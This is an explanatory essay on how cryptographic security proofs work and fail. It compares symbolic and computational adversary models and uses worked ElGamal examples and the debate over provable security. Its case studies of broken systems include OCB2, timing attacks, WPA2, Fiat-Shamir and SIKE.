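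Cortier and Kremer report that in 2012 David Basin and colleagues used automated tools to find flaws in ISO/IEC 9798, an older international standard for confirming identities, and that the standard now includes their corrections. Another team built a tool for hardware security tokens, which store keys for banks and companies, and used it to find new attacks on more than ten commercial products.

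### Moves that are not in the rules

A proof in this model covers only an adversary limited to the listed moves. Halpern and Pucella illustrate this with a deliberately silly protocol called Duck-Duck-Goose, in which an agent sends her secret key over the network one bit at a time. Anyone who listens and knows the protocol learns the key, but the standard rules contain no step from "these bits went by in this order" to "this is the key", so the analysis misses the leak. The rules also leave out lucky guesses, since they contain no probabilities. *The Secrets Must Not Flow* points out that Tamarin's adversary likewise cannot exploit a weakness in the encryption algorithm or measure how long a computation takes.

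A model can also make the adversary too strong, which leads designers to make some unnecessary repairs. Paulson complains of published "attacks" in which the adversary puts two nonces into a field that has room for one, or random junk into a timestamp. The analysts had ignored the lengths and types of the fields, and since the security community rewards new attacks, they had little reason to look again. Herley's asymmetry would lead us to expect such mistakes to survive, but anyone who compares the lengths of the fields can expose these.

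Mistakes that make the adversary too weak are worse, and Paulson describes one of his own. He had verified a protocol that lets any number of parties obtain session keys in a single run. To get around American export controls on encryption, its designers had hidden the keys by combining them with random-looking values using exclusive-or, an operation on bits that undoes itself when repeated with the same value. Paulson had no way to reason about exclusive-or, so he replaced it with ideal encryption and proved that version secure. Peter Ryan and Steve Schneider then showed that with exclusive-or, any one dishonest participant could obtain every session key issued in the run.

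Later models include equations for exclusive-or, such as x ⊕ x = 0, so that the adversary can use the cancellation. Researchers have also looked for conditions under which a proof about ideal encryption also holds for real encryption. But a model includes only the equations somebody thought to add, while a real attacker can run any computation he has time for on strings of bits.

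## The computationally limited adversary, security games and reductions

Cryptographers' other main model starts from that real attacker. The adversary may run any program on the bits it sees, rather than choose from a list of permitted moves, and the model limits only how long the program can run. An older theory has no time limit, but few users can meet its requirements.

### Secrecy against unlimited computing power

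In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon asked how well a cipher can protect a message from an enemy with unlimited time and manpower. His standard was perfect secrecy, which means that seeing the ciphertext doesn't change the probability the enemy assigns to any possible message.

The one-time pad, which Shannon calls the Vernam system, meets this standard. Alice and Bob share a string of random bits as long as the message, and Alice combines the two with exclusive-or, which flips each message bit where the key bit is 1. Suppose the message is a single bit, 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no", and the enemy sees a 1. Either Alice wrote "yes" and the key bit was 1, or she wrote "no" and the key bit was 0. The two keys are equally likely, so the ciphertext is no evidence for either answer. For a longer message, each possible text of that length matches the ciphertext under exactly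 one key, and all keys are equally likely, so the enemy again learns nothing about which text Alice sent.

Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as possible messages. If no key turned a given ciphertext into a certain message, the enemy could rule that message out, so every message needs a key that leads to it, and each key turns the ciphertext into only one message. A company that wants to send a terabyte in perfect secrecy must therefore first deliver a terabyte of key. It can't reuse the key, because combining the two ciphertexts cancels the key and leaves a mixture of the two messages. Shannon thought such systems suitable for correspondence between the highest levels of command, or where only a few messages are possible.

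The guarantee is also limited to secrecy. An active adversary who flips the single bit in the example turns "yes" into "no", or the reverse, without knowing which Alice wrote.

With a shorter key, a long enough ciphertext usually has only one sensible solution, and the cipher's security depends on how much work it takes to find that solution. In simple substitution, where each letter of the alphabet stands for another, about 30 letters of English are enough to determine the solution. Trying all the keys at a million per second would take trillions of years, but codebreakers have faster methods. Shannon calculated that counting how often each letter appears in a 200-letter ciphertext reduces the number of possible keys by a factor of about a trillion.

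A large number of keys and resistance to known attacks therefore prove little about a cipher's security. Shannon noted that many ciphers designed to resist all known attacks were later broken by new ones. He suggested designing a cipher so that breaking it would require solving some laborious problem. He did not expect to turn this idea into theorems, and others took more than thirty years to do so.

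### What the ciphertext gives away

When Goldwasser and Micali (1984) wrote *Probabilistic Encryption*, public-key encryption relied on trapdoor functions, which anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can undo. They pointed out that this property is weaker than what users need. A function may be hard to undo for random inputs but easy for English sentences. It may also hide the message as a whole while revealing part of it. They had in mind a scheme for playing poker over the telephone, in which the players exchanged encrypted cards. Another researcher had noticed that one bit of information about a hidden card was easy to compute, which would ruin the game if that bit revealed the card's colour.

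If the same message always produces the same ciphertext, anyone who suspects that Alice sent "yes" can encrypt "yes" with Bob's public key and compare. Goldwasser and Micali therefore made encryption random, so that each message has a huge number of possible ciphertexts. In their scheme, Bob publishes a number n, the product of two secret primes, and a number y that has no square root modulo n, meaning that no whole number's square leaves the same remainder as y when divided by n. To send a 0, Alice squares a random number modulo n. To send a 1, she also multiplies by y. Bob can tell the two cases apart because he knows the primes, and nobody knows a fast way to do it without them. The method is inefficient because it turns every bit of the message into a number about as long as n.

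Their definition of security outlasted the scheme. It requires that whatever an efficient adversary can compute about the message from the ciphertext, it could also have computed without the ciphertext. They describe this as a "polynomially bounded version" of Shannon's perfect secrecy. The ciphertext may determine the message completely, as long as extracting any information about the message from it takes too much time.

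Cryptographers usually work with an equivalent definition in the form of a security game, a contest between the adversary and a challenger who plays the honest parties. Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of Games*, gives it in four steps:

1. The challenger generates a key pair and gives the adversary the public key.
2. The adversary chooses two messages, m₀ and m₁.
3. The challenger flips a fair coin to get b, which is 0 or 1, and gives the adversary an encryption of m_b.
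4. The adversary guesses b.

Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the measure of an attack is how far it departs from that:

> advantage = | Pr[the guess is right] − 1/2 |

The scheme is secure if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage. Both adjectives are defined in terms of a security parameter, roughly the length of the key. An adversary is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in that parameter, and an advantage is negligible if it eventually falls below 1 divided by any polynomial.

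Although the game involves only two messages, it covers every kind of leak. If a ciphertext revealed whether a message mentions money, for example, the adversary could win by choosing one message that does and one that doesn't. Goldwasser and Micali proved in general that a scheme that passes this test hides every property of the message, even properties that are hard to compute. Encryption without randomness fails the test because the adversary can encrypt m₀ itself, compare the result with the ciphertext it was given, and reach the maximum advantage of 1/2.

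### A reduction in full

ElGamal encryption, named after its inventor Taher Elgamal, is simple enough that its security proof can be given in full. It works with the powers of a fixed number g modulo a large prime. For example, with the prime 23 and g = 2, the powers are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6 and 12, and then they return to 1. These eleven numbers form the group, and the messages are members of it. The groups used in practice are far too large to list.

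- **Keys.** Bob picks a random secret x and publishes g^x.
- **Encryption.** Alice picks a fresh random y and computes (g^x)^y, which is g^(xy). She sends Bob the pair g^y and g^(xy)·m.
- **Decryption.** Bob raises g^y to the power x, which also gives g^(xy), and divides by it.

If x = 6, Bob publishes 18. To send the message 3 with y = 4, Alice computes g^y = 16 and g^(xy) = 4, and sends the pair (16, 12). Bob raises 16 to the power 6, gets 4, and recovers 12/4 = 3.

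The number g^(xy) serves as a one-time pad, with multiplication in place of exclusive-or. Secrecy would be perfect if this number were random and independent of everything the adversary sees, but the adversary sees g^x and g^y, which determine it. The decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption (DDH) is that no efficient program can tell a triple (g^x, g^y, g^(xy)) from a triple (g^x, g^y, g^z), where x, y and z are all random. The program receives a triple of one kind or the other and outputs 1 or 0. Its DDH advantage is the difference between its chances of outputting 1 on the two kinds.

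Whether the assumption holds depends on the group. It is false if we replace the eleven powers of 2 with all 22 non-zero remainders modulo 23, which are the powers of g = 5. In this larger group, the even powers of g are exactly the squares, and there is a fast test for squares. An adversary can therefore find out whether x and y are even, work out whether xy is even, and check whether the third number fits. A genuine triple always passes this check and a random one passes half the time, so the adversary's advantage is 1/2. The test doesn't help in the smaller group, because all eleven powers of 2 are squares.

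Suppose an adversary A attacks ElGamal and guesses b correctly with probability 1/2 + ε. Shoup's proof uses A to build a program D that attacks DDH. D receives a triple (X, Y, Z) and must determine which kind it is.

1. D gives X to A as Bob's public key.
2. A chooses two messages, m₀ and m₁.
3. D flips a fair coin to get b and gives A the pair (Y, Z·m_b) as the ciphertext.
4. A guesses b. If the guess is right, D outputs 1, and otherwise it outputs 0.

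If Z is g^(xy), then A receives exactly what it would receive in the real game. It guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + ε, so D outputs 1 with that probability.

If Z is random, then Z·m_b is equally likely to be any member of the group, whichever message D encrypted. This is Shannon's argument again. Nothing that A has seen depends on b, so it guesses correctly with probability exactly 1/2, however much computing power it has. D's advantage is the difference between the two cases:

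> (1/2 + ε) − 1/2 = ε

An adversary who picks the right message 51% of the time therefore yields a DDH solver with advantage 0.01. D needs little more computation than A, since it adds only a coin flip and a multiplication. If the DDH assumption holds for the group, ε must be negligible.

Because D runs A without examining how it works, one short argument can cover every efficient adversary, including those that use methods nobody has thought of yet. Nowak (2007) checked a version of this proof in *A Framework for Game-Based Security Proofs* using a proof assistant, a program that verifies each logical step.

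### The same scheme against a stronger adversary

The adversary in Goldwasser and Micali's paper is a "passive line-tapper". It can encrypt whatever it likes with Bob's public key, but it can't get anything decrypted. In practice, though, strangers can often send Bob a ciphertext and learn something from his response, as in Dolev and Yao's first example, where Bob decrypts whatever arrives and sends the contents back.

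The chosen-ciphertext game gives the adversary this power in full. It can ask the challenger to decrypt any ciphertext it likes, before or after it receives the target, except for the target itself. (Without the exception, it would simply ask for the answer.)

ElGamal fails completely in this game. The target is a pair (Y, C), in which C = g^(xy)·m_b. The adversary multiplies the second part by g and asks for the decryption of (Y, g·C). This is a different ciphertext, so the challenger has to answer:

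> g·C / g^(xy) = g·m_b

The adversary divides by g, sees which message it has, and wins every time without learning Bob's key or solving any instance of DDH. In the small example, doubling the second number turns the target (16, 12) into (16, 1), because 24 leaves the remainder 1 when divided by 23. Bob decrypts this to 6, and half of 6 is Alice's message, 3.

The theorem about ElGamal remains true, because it covers only eavesdroppers. Its proof doesn't carry over to the new game, where D would have to answer A's requests for decryption. Bob can answer them because he knows x, but D has only g^x. To prove a scheme secure in the stronger game, its designers have to find a way for the reduction to answer these requests without the secret key. Efficient schemes with such proofs exist, under assumptions that most cryptographers consider reasonable.

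### Putting numbers on the guarantee

"Negligible" describes what happens as keys grow without limit, so a bank cannot use it to decide how long its keys should be. In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, Koblitz and Menezes (2019) discuss the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, which produces random-looking bits by repeatedly squaring a number modulo n and keeping the last few bits each time. A theorem states that it can safely keep on the order of log log n bits, and some people took this to mean 9 bits per squaring when n is 768 bits long. Koblitz and Menezes put those figures into the best explicit bounds available. One of the bounds guaranteed security only against an adversary whose running time was less than a huge negative number, so it guaranteed nothing for those figures.

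Bellare and Rogaway's remedy was concrete security, which makes explicit the adversary's running time t, the number q of queries it makes, and its probability of success. A query is any request that the game allows, such as asking for the tag on a message. The bound for the CBC MAC is stated in terms of these quantities. A concrete reduction also shows how much advantage it loses and how much running time it adds when it turns an attack into an algorithm for the hard problem. The ElGamal reduction is tight, because D has the same advantage as A and takes about the same time.

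Many reductions are looser, and a variant of ElGamal shows how the loss arises. In Shoup's version for messages that are bit strings, Alice applies a hash function H to g^(xy) and combines the result with her message by exclusive-or. A hash function is a public procedure that turns its input into a short, random-looking string. One security proof for this variant uses the random oracle model, also due to Bellare and Rogaway, which replaces H with a black box that everyone, including the adversary, must consult. The box returns a fresh random string for each new input and gives the same answer whenever that input is repeated.

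If the adversary never asks the box about g^(xy), the string that masks the message is completely random from its point of view, and it can only guess. Its advantage is therefore at most the probability that it asks about g^(xy). To ask, it must first compute g^(xy) from g^x and g^y.

This gives us a program that computes g^(xy). It runs the adversary, answers its queries with random strings, and then picks one of the q queries at random as its own answer. It has to pick at random because recognising the right one would mean solving DDH. If no program with similar running time can compute g^(xy) with probability greater than p, then

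> ε ≤ q × p

Suppose p is 2^-80 and the adversary makes 2^40 queries. In practice the adversary evaluates the hash function on its own computer, so at a billion evaluations per second this many queries would take only about 18 minutes. The bound is 2^40 × 2^-80 = 2^-40, or about one in a trillion. A designer who chose the group to limit the adversary's chance of success to 2^-80 has therefore proved a limit of only 2^-40. To prove 2^-80 against this adversary, she would need a group in which p is 2^-120, which means longer numbers and slower encryption. The proof fails to exclude an attack with success probability 2^-40, but such an attack may not exist.

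The loss looks worse when we measure it in work. If a reduction loses a factor of 2^40 and the hard problem takes 2^80 steps, the proof guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2^40 steps. At a billion steps per second, 2^80 steps take about 38 million years, while 2^40 steps take about 18 minutes.

The proof has a looser bound but makes a weaker assumption, that g^(xy) is hard to compute, whereas the earlier proof assumed that it is hard even to recognise. It also requires a random oracle, and no real hash function is one, because anybody can read and run its code. Koblitz and Menezes cite Bernstein's suggestion that we read the random oracle model as restricting the attack, which may not exploit any particular features of the hash function. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi showed that this restriction can matter by constructing schemes that are secure in the model but insecure with every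 actual hash function. Koblitz and Menezes answer that these schemes are contrived and violate obvious cryptographic principles, and that two decades of study have produced no convincing failure of the model in practice.

### Connecting the two adversary models

Dolev-Yao proofs treat anything the adversary can't derive as completely secret. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) write in *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks* that this assumption about real encryption originally had no foundation. For example, anyone can turn an ElGamal encryption of m into an encryption of 2m, but the Dolev-Yao rules don't include this operation. A protocol could therefore have a correct Dolev-Yao proof and still fail when implemented with ElGamal.

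Backes and Schunter (2006), in *From Absence of Certain Vulnerabilities towards Security Proofs*, accept the Dolev-Yao model as a tool for finding flaws, since an attack within it also works on the real protocol. They object to calling the absence of such attacks a proof of security, because real encryption differs from the model's ideal encryption and because the model limits the attacker to listed moves. A protocol for shopping software that collects signed offers from several shops passed a machine-checked analysis of this kind, but was then broken by a dishonest shop that sent out its own software to collect replacement offers.

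Proving everything in the computational model would avoid both problems, but such proofs are hard to carry out for whole protocols. They must cover every way the parties' steps can interleave, with a reduction for each case, and people make mistakes in such long proofs. The appealing alternative is to prove once that the Dolev-Yao rules are accurate for sufficiently strong encryption, and then analyze each protocol with the automated tools.

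Abadi and Rogaway obtained the first such result in 2000, for shared-key encryption. Donnelly explains a public-key version in *Soundness of the Formal Model for Active Adversaries*. A message's pattern is the message with a blank box in place of each part that the adversary can't decrypt. Each box shows only the key and the shape of the contents. If two messages have the same pattern, no efficient adversary can tell the corresponding bit strings apart with more than negligible advantage. The proof fills in the boxes one at a time, and an adversary who notices any of the changes can also win the encryption game.

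The proof excludes key cycles, in which two private keys are each sent encrypted under the other's public key. As in the ElGamal proof, the reduction has to construct everything the adversary sees without knowing the private key for the target ciphertext. It can't do this if a message contains that key. Later proofs allowed cycles but required encryption with a different security property.

Abadi and Rogaway's adversary could only listen, but most attacks on protocols, including Lowe's, need an adversary that also sends messages. Donnelly follows a result by Jonathan Herzog that covers this case. If the encryption is secure in the chosen-ciphertext game and there are no key cycles, an efficient adversary has only a negligible chance of producing a message that the Dolev-Yao rules don't allow it to derive. This stronger kind of encryption prevents moves such as doubling an encrypted number.

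Backes and colleagues built a library of cryptographic operations in two versions. In the ideal version, a command to encrypt a message only creates a database entry and records who knows about it. The real version produces actual ciphertexts and signatures. They proved that the real version securely implements the ideal one against any active attack, even when a protocol nests the operations (for example, by encrypting a signed message). The proof is 68 pages long, but nobody has to repeat it for each new protocol.

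Backes and colleagues first applied the library to Lowe's repaired version of the Needham-Schroeder protocol, which Lowe had proved secure only against the Dolev-Yao adversary. They showed that the protocol is also secure against efficient adversaries that manipulate bits in any way they like, if the encryption is secure in the chosen-ciphertext game and includes small additions such as tags. Another researcher proved this independently at about the same time, and also showed that encryption secure only against eavesdroppers is not enough for this protocol.

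These results don't cover everything that protocol designers use. Some of the same researchers later showed that the usual Dolev-Yao treatments of hash functions and exclusive-or, the operation behind Paulson's earlier error, cannot be justified in general. The results also don't address Backes and Schunter's other complaint, because the dishonest shop never exploited the difference between ideal and real cryptography. An analyst who added the shop's move to the Dolev-Yao rules would find the attack.

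### What Koblitz and Menezes object to

Computational proofs have critics too. Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes, a leading researcher in the same field, argued in *Another look at "provable security"* (2007) that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography and frequently leads to "confusing and misleading" papers. The article had appeared online a year earlier, and Goldreich (2006) replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* that its claims were "utterly wrong" and its outlook reactionary.

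Part of the quarrel is about words. Koblitz and Menezes think that "proof" suggests to outsiders complete certainty and something so technical that only specialists may question it. They would prefer "argument", which any educated person can try to follow and dispute. They fear that engineers will hear that a protocol is proven secure and stop examining it. Goldreich also dislikes the phrase "provable security", because he thinks "provable" adds nothing once someone has established that a system is secure. The two sides disagree less on this point than their tone suggests, and Bellare had already expressed a similar doubt.

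Goldreich disagrees more deeply with Koblitz and Menezes about what should happen when a formal result conflicts with an expert's judgement. He accuses them of trusting intuition over rigorous analysis in such cases, and considers this especially dangerous in cryptography. The adversary acts after the designer has finished the system, and looks for something the designer didn't expect. The designer's intuition is therefore a poor guide to what the adversary will try. For the same reason, Goldreich thinks it makes little sense to assume anything about the adversary's strategy, and that only assumptions about its computational abilities are justifiable.

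Koblitz and Menezes still think security proofs are useful because they force designers to be precise, exclude whole categories of attack, and sometimes expose a weakness when a reduction fails. They agree with the cryptographer Jonathan Katz that dismissing proofs for falling short of pure mathematics would be "snobbery at its purest". They also cite Brian Snow's observation that a proof helps attackers too, by showing them which attacks not to waste time on.

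A reduction is worth little if it assumes that an artificial problem is hard. Koblitz and Menezes describe problems that cryptographers invented for a single protocol, some of which are little more than restatements of the attacker's task. Few people have a reason to study such a problem, and a researcher who solves it may find that the protocol itself survives and that its promoters have already published a new proof based on a slightly different problem. When researchers do study one, it may turn out to be easy. One encryption scheme relied on a new problem about systems of equations, and its designers claimed that an attack would take about 2^80 steps, but other cryptographers recovered private keys in 5 minutes for one choice of parameters and 30 minutes for another.

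Goldreich answers that the simpler an assumption is, the better we can judge whether it is true, so cryptographers should start from simple assumptions and derive the security of complicated systems from them. This is a good defence of the method, but it means accepting the objection to proofs that start from complicated assumptions. Goldwasser herself, writing with Yael Kalai, has warned that the field could reach an absurd stage at which a proof's underlying assumption is that the scheme is secure.

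**Loose reductions.** Koblitz and Menezes complain that designers often prove a loose bound and then choose key lengths as if it were tight. The factor lost in the reduction sometimes corresponds to a real attack. Several encryption schemes with single-user proofs have attacks that run n times faster when the adversary only needs to break into any one of n users' accounts. In other cases the loss seems to come only from the method of proof. For example, one elliptic-curve reduction is tight if all users share a curve, but nobody knows a tight one if each user picks a different curve. Taken literally, that difference would favour sharing a curve, but Koblitz and Menezes think it defies common sense that sharing would make anyone's key safer. The looseness of a reduction is therefore not enough to tell us whether a system is weak.

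They make this criticism most forcefully about lattice-based encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Its supporters advertise a theorem that breaking a typical instance is at least as hard as solving the hardest instances of another problem. Chris Peikert, a leading researcher in the area, calls this a "hard-and-fast guarantee" that prevents the unexpected weaknesses found in other schemes. But Menezes and other colleagues calculated that, for one reasonable choice of parameters, the theorem's reduction loses a factor of 2^504. With a loss that large, the theorem may still be evidence that the design has no structural flaw, but designers can't use it to decide how large the keys should be.

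**The choice of adversary class.** One dispute concerns NMAC, a method for computing message tags with a hash function. In 2006 Bellare proved NMAC secure under a weaker assumption than before, and concluded that with the hash function MD5 it could withstand about 2^44 queries for messages of up to about a million blocks. His reduction relied on a pair of messages that maximises a certain probability. Such a pair must exist, but nobody knows a practical way to find it, so Bellare was in effect using a larger adversary class, whose members may be given the pair as a hint.

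Koblitz and Menezes object that covering the larger class of adversaries also changes the assumption behind the proof. Many theorists regard the larger class as an advantage because it seems to make the guarantee stronger, but the proof now requires the hash function's central component to withstand adversaries with hints, and Bellare had estimated its strength from attacks without them. Hints make simple attacks possible. For example, some input must make the fifth bit of the output 1 for more keys than any other input does. An adversary given that input as a hint can distinguish the component from a random function better than by guessing keys. When Koblitz and Menezes redid the calculation with such attacks, the guarantee for MD5 fell from 2^44 queries to at most 2^22, or about four million.

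Their logic seems right, whatever one thinks of their wider campaign. Enlarging the adversary class strengthens both the theorem's conclusion and the assumption it depends on. Neither version of the theorem implies the other, and evidence for the assumption with one class may not support it with the other.

Cryptographers have conceded the most about mistakes in their proofs. In a talk, Zanella, Barthe and colleagues (2009) quote Bellare and Rogaway's warning that many proofs have become "essentially unverifiable" and that the field may be approaching "a crisis of rigor". They also quote Shai Halevi, who thinks that cryptographers produce more proofs than they carefully check, and that some published proofs are wrong as a result. Shoup offered sequences of games partly as a remedy. The prover changes the game in small steps, each simple enough to check separately, until the adversary can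 do no better than guess. Zanella and colleagues wanted to check such proofs by computer, as Nowak had done for ElGamal.

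## How a proven guarantee fails in practice

A computer can check every step of a proof, but not whether the premises hold for a real device or whether the proven property is the right one. When a proven system fails, we can usually identify which part of the claim was false, and it was a different part in each of the following cases.

### A wrong proof: OCB2

OCB2 is an encryption method that also protects messages from alteration. Rogaway published it with a security proof in 2004, and it later became part of an international standard. According to the theorem, an adversary who can't break the underlying block cipher has almost no chance of forging a message.

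In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that the theorem was false. OCB2 treats the last block of a message differently from the others, and the proof relied on a lemma that holds only if no position ever gets both treatments. An adversary can break this condition by having a two-block message encrypted and then sending the receiver a one-block message, in which the first block is also the last. The adversary needs only one encrypted message of its choosing to create a forgery that the receiver always accepts. Within weeks, other researchers extended the attack to read messages as well.

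The guarantee failed because of a mistake in the proof, not because anyone had broken the block cipher. The mistake went unnoticed for fourteen years in the work of a founder of concrete security. This seems to justify Halevi's worry that cryptographers write more proofs than they carefully check.

### A power left out: timing

The theorem can also be true and cover the wrong adversary. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that the time a device takes to compute with a secret key can reveal the key. In the small ElGamal example, Bob raises 16 to his secret power 6, modulo 23. Computers typically do this one binary digit of the exponent at a time, and 6 is 110 in binary:

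1. The first digit is 1, so Bob starts with 16.
2. The second digit is 1, so he squares to get 3 and then multiplies by 16 to get 2.
3. The third digit is 0, so he only squares, and gets 4.

Each 1 after the key's first binary digit requires an extra multiplication, so anyone who can watch each step can read off the key. Kocher needed only the total time for each of many known inputs. Some multiplications take slightly longer than others, depending on the numbers. An adversary who already has the first few digits can work out, for each input, whether the next multiplication would be slow. If the next digit is 1, the inputs predicted to be slow take longer on average. If it is 0, that multiplication never happens and there is no such difference. The work grows in proportion to the number of digits, whereas trying every key takes twice as long for each extra digit.

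In the chosen-ciphertext game, the challenger returns the decrypted message but not the time it took to decrypt it. Kocher's adversary can measure that time, which is access outside the proofs' model, so it doesn't need to solve the hard problem.

Daniel Gruss, a security researcher at Graz University of Technology, gives a more recent example, similar to the keypad, in *Every Threat Model is Wrong*. A program checks a six-digit login code by comparing it with the user's entry digit by digit and stopping at the first mismatch. The code has a million possible values, but an adversary who can see how far the comparison got needs at most ten tries for each digit, or 60 in all.

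### The wrong property: WPA2

In 2017, WPA2 protected most Wi-Fi networks. When a laptop joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. Researchers proved in 2005 that this key stays secret and that each side is talking to the right partner. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens later found a way to read the traffic without violating either property.

The laptop encrypts each packet by taking its exclusive-or with a string computed from the key and a packet number. The packet number serves as a nonce, so it must never repeat under the same key. The laptop installs the key when the third message arrives and starts counting packets from the beginning. Since radio messages often get lost, the access point sends the third message again if it gets no reply. An adversary can exploit this by blocking the reply, so that the laptop receives the third message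 again, reinstalls the same key and restarts its count. The laptop then encrypts new packets with strings it has already used. As with a reused one-time pad, an adversary who can guess the contents of one packet can read the other packet encrypted with the same string.

The encryption method had its own security proof, which assumed that nonces never repeat. The proof about the four messages did not cover what the laptop does with the key afterwards. Both theorems were true, but neither guaranteed that the laptop would use the key without repeating a nonce.

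### An idealisation that did not carry over: Fiat–Shamir

Some systems, including blockchains, let one computer run a program and convince others of the result without them having to rerun it. In the interactive version, the prover first commits to its claims. The verifier then sends a random challenge and checks a single combination of numbers that depends on the challenge. The Fiat–Shamir transform removes this exchange by having the prover compute the challenge itself, as a hash of everything it has sent so far. Cryptographers can prove that this is safe in the random oracle model.

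All the known counterexamples were contrived until Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, broke a standard protocol, GKR. A toy version gives the idea. Suppose a program outputs two numbers, a and b, and a dishonest prover claims that both are 0. Given the challenge r, the verifier checks only whether

> (1 − r)·a + r·b = 0

If the real output is anything else, at most one value of r passes this check, so a random challenge will almost certainly expose the lie. But the program may contain the code of the hash function. It can then compute r for itself and output a = r and b = r − 1, which gives

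> (1 − r)·r + r·(r − 1) = 0

The check always succeeds, although a and b are never both 0. This is impossible in the random oracle model, because nobody can put a black box inside a program.

The attack extends beyond the toy example. Given any program, Khovratovich and colleagues can construct another that behaves identically, but for which they can "prove" any output they choose.

Experts disagree about how much this matters. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, considers the vulnerable cases still highly contrived and expects no practical break. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025), calls the ideal models "bogus" and warns that they can give us confidence in schemes that are totally insecure. The protocol is standard and only the program is contrived. That is some reassurance where a system's users choose the program,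 but little where strangers can submit their own, because an adversary will submit a contrived one. The result also weakens Koblitz and Menezes's defence of the random oracle model, which relied on the lack of any convincing failure in practice.

### A false hardness assumption: SIKE

SIKE was a key-agreement method that its designers hoped would withstand quantum computers. It used elliptic curves, which are sets of points with a rule for adding any two of them, and isogenies, which are maps between curves that preserve addition. The secret was an isogeny, and an adversary who saw the two curves it connected was supposed to be unable to find it.

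SIKE is built on SIDH, a scheme from 2011. According to Castryck and Decru (2023), in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, the best general attack on an ordinary computer took about p^(1/4) steps, where p is a large public prime. In the smallest version proposed to NIST, p has 434 bits, so the attack would take about 2^108 steps. On 5 July 2022, NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition for quantum-resistant standards. By the end of the month, Castryck and Decru had posted an attack that breaks the 434-bit version in about an hour. In *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, Sutherland (2022) stressed that the attack was not theoretical and used a single processor core to solve a smaller challenge for which Microsoft had offered $50,000.

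To agree on a common key, SIDH users must publish both their curves and where their secret isogenies send certain points. The attack exploits this extra information about the points. Onuki (2022) notes in *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について* that nobody has used this approach to attack the plain problem of finding an isogeny between two curves. The false assumption therefore concerned a special problem that cryptographers had devised for one protocol, and Koblitz and Menezes had warned about assumptions of this kind.

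David Jao, one of SIDH's inventors, immediately accepted the result. In *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Jao, 2022), he mentioned a change to the starting curve that might stop the attack, but warned that "attacks always get better, never worse". Damien Robert soon found an attack that works for any starting curve. SIKE's reduction is still correct. Anyone who can break SIKE can solve the underlying problem, but anyone with a laptop can now solve that problem.

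### Does the adversary just step outside the model?

Gruss thinks failures of this kind are unavoidable. Gruss argues that being more pessimistic than reality is enough to make a model good only when there is no adversary, because an adversary can "just step outside the threat model" and attack the system differently. Designers often assume that pessimism is always enough.

One example from the talk is SnailLoad, which infers which website or video somebody is viewing from small delays in their internet connection. Any server they are connected to can measure these delays. Another is Rowhammer, which changes bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows, without writing to the bits that change. Vendors sometimes reply that such an attack is outside their threat model. Gruss considers this answer almost nonsensical, since the attack works anyway.

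The thesis fits timing attacks and the bank-card fraud, but not every failure of a proven system. The attack on SIKE uses only public information and an ordinary computer, which the model allowed. The forgery attack on OCB2 follows the rules of the security game, and the attacker on WPA2 only blocks and delays messages, as any Dolev-Yao adversary can. Assuming a more powerful adversary would not have saved any of these three systems.

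Nor does the thesis count against writing the model down. An explicit model lets engineers find the premise that failed, and that usually tells them what to change:

| Case | What was false | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| OCB2 | A lemma's condition always holds | Treat the last block like the others |
| Timing attacks | The adversary sees only inputs and outputs | Multiply the input by a secret random number first, and correct the result afterwards |
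| WPA2 | A secret key is enough to keep traffic secret | Never restart the count for a key already in use |
| Fiat–Shamir | Programs can't contain the hash function | Use a hash function too complex for the programs to compute |
| SIKE | The isogeny is hard to find even with the extra points | None for SIKE, but other isogeny schemes don't publish the points |

After the WPA2 attack, Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger (2020) added the missing step to a Tamarin model and proved that the repaired standard resists key reinstallation. This is the cycle of counterexample and repair that Böhme recommends. Lowe's one-word repair of the Needham-Schroeder protocol is an earlier example.

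This reply has limits because the repair comes too late for anyone whose messages an adversary has already read. Some powers missing from the adversary model also have no easy remedy. Vendors tell programmers to write code whose running time doesn't depend on secrets, but Gruss points out that general-purpose software can't meet this requirement.

Gruss's own proposals depend on explicit models. One is to separate the threats a system is meant to stop from those nobody yet knows how to handle. Another is to direct research at whatever the model leaves out, which requires knowing what it includes. A third is to protect memory with a cryptographic tag that detects any number of changed bits, after which the processor searches for the correct data. An adversary who changes bits can then slow the computer down but can't corrupt its results. This works whether the bits change because of Rowhammer,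 low voltage or something nobody has discovered. A model that describes the effects an adversary can cause will probably last longer than one that lists the known ways of causing them.

### Hardness as "no attack found"

SIKE's designers had believed their assumption for eleven years before an attack broke it. The assumptions that remain, such as the hardness of factoring and the strength of the cipher inside the CBC MAC, are also supported only by the fact that no one has found an attack. A security proof by reduction still relies on this kind of evidence, but for one small mathematical problem rather than a whole system.

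It is worth basing a system's security on the difficulty of a fixed problem such as factoring. Factoring is the same problem that it was in 1977, and thousands of products rely on it, so each failed attempt to solve it is evidence about all of them. A web browser, by contrast, changes every few weeks, so last year's failed attacks are weak evidence about today's version. Progress on factoring is also visible before it becomes dangerous. In 1977 the inventors of RSA, the public-key system that relies on factoring, published a 129-digit number as a challenge and estimated that factoring it would take 40 quadrillion years. Hundreds of volunteers using better algorithms factored it in 1994. The record reached 250 digits in 2020, and the keys in common use have 617. But if a shared assumption fails, everything that relies on it fails at once.

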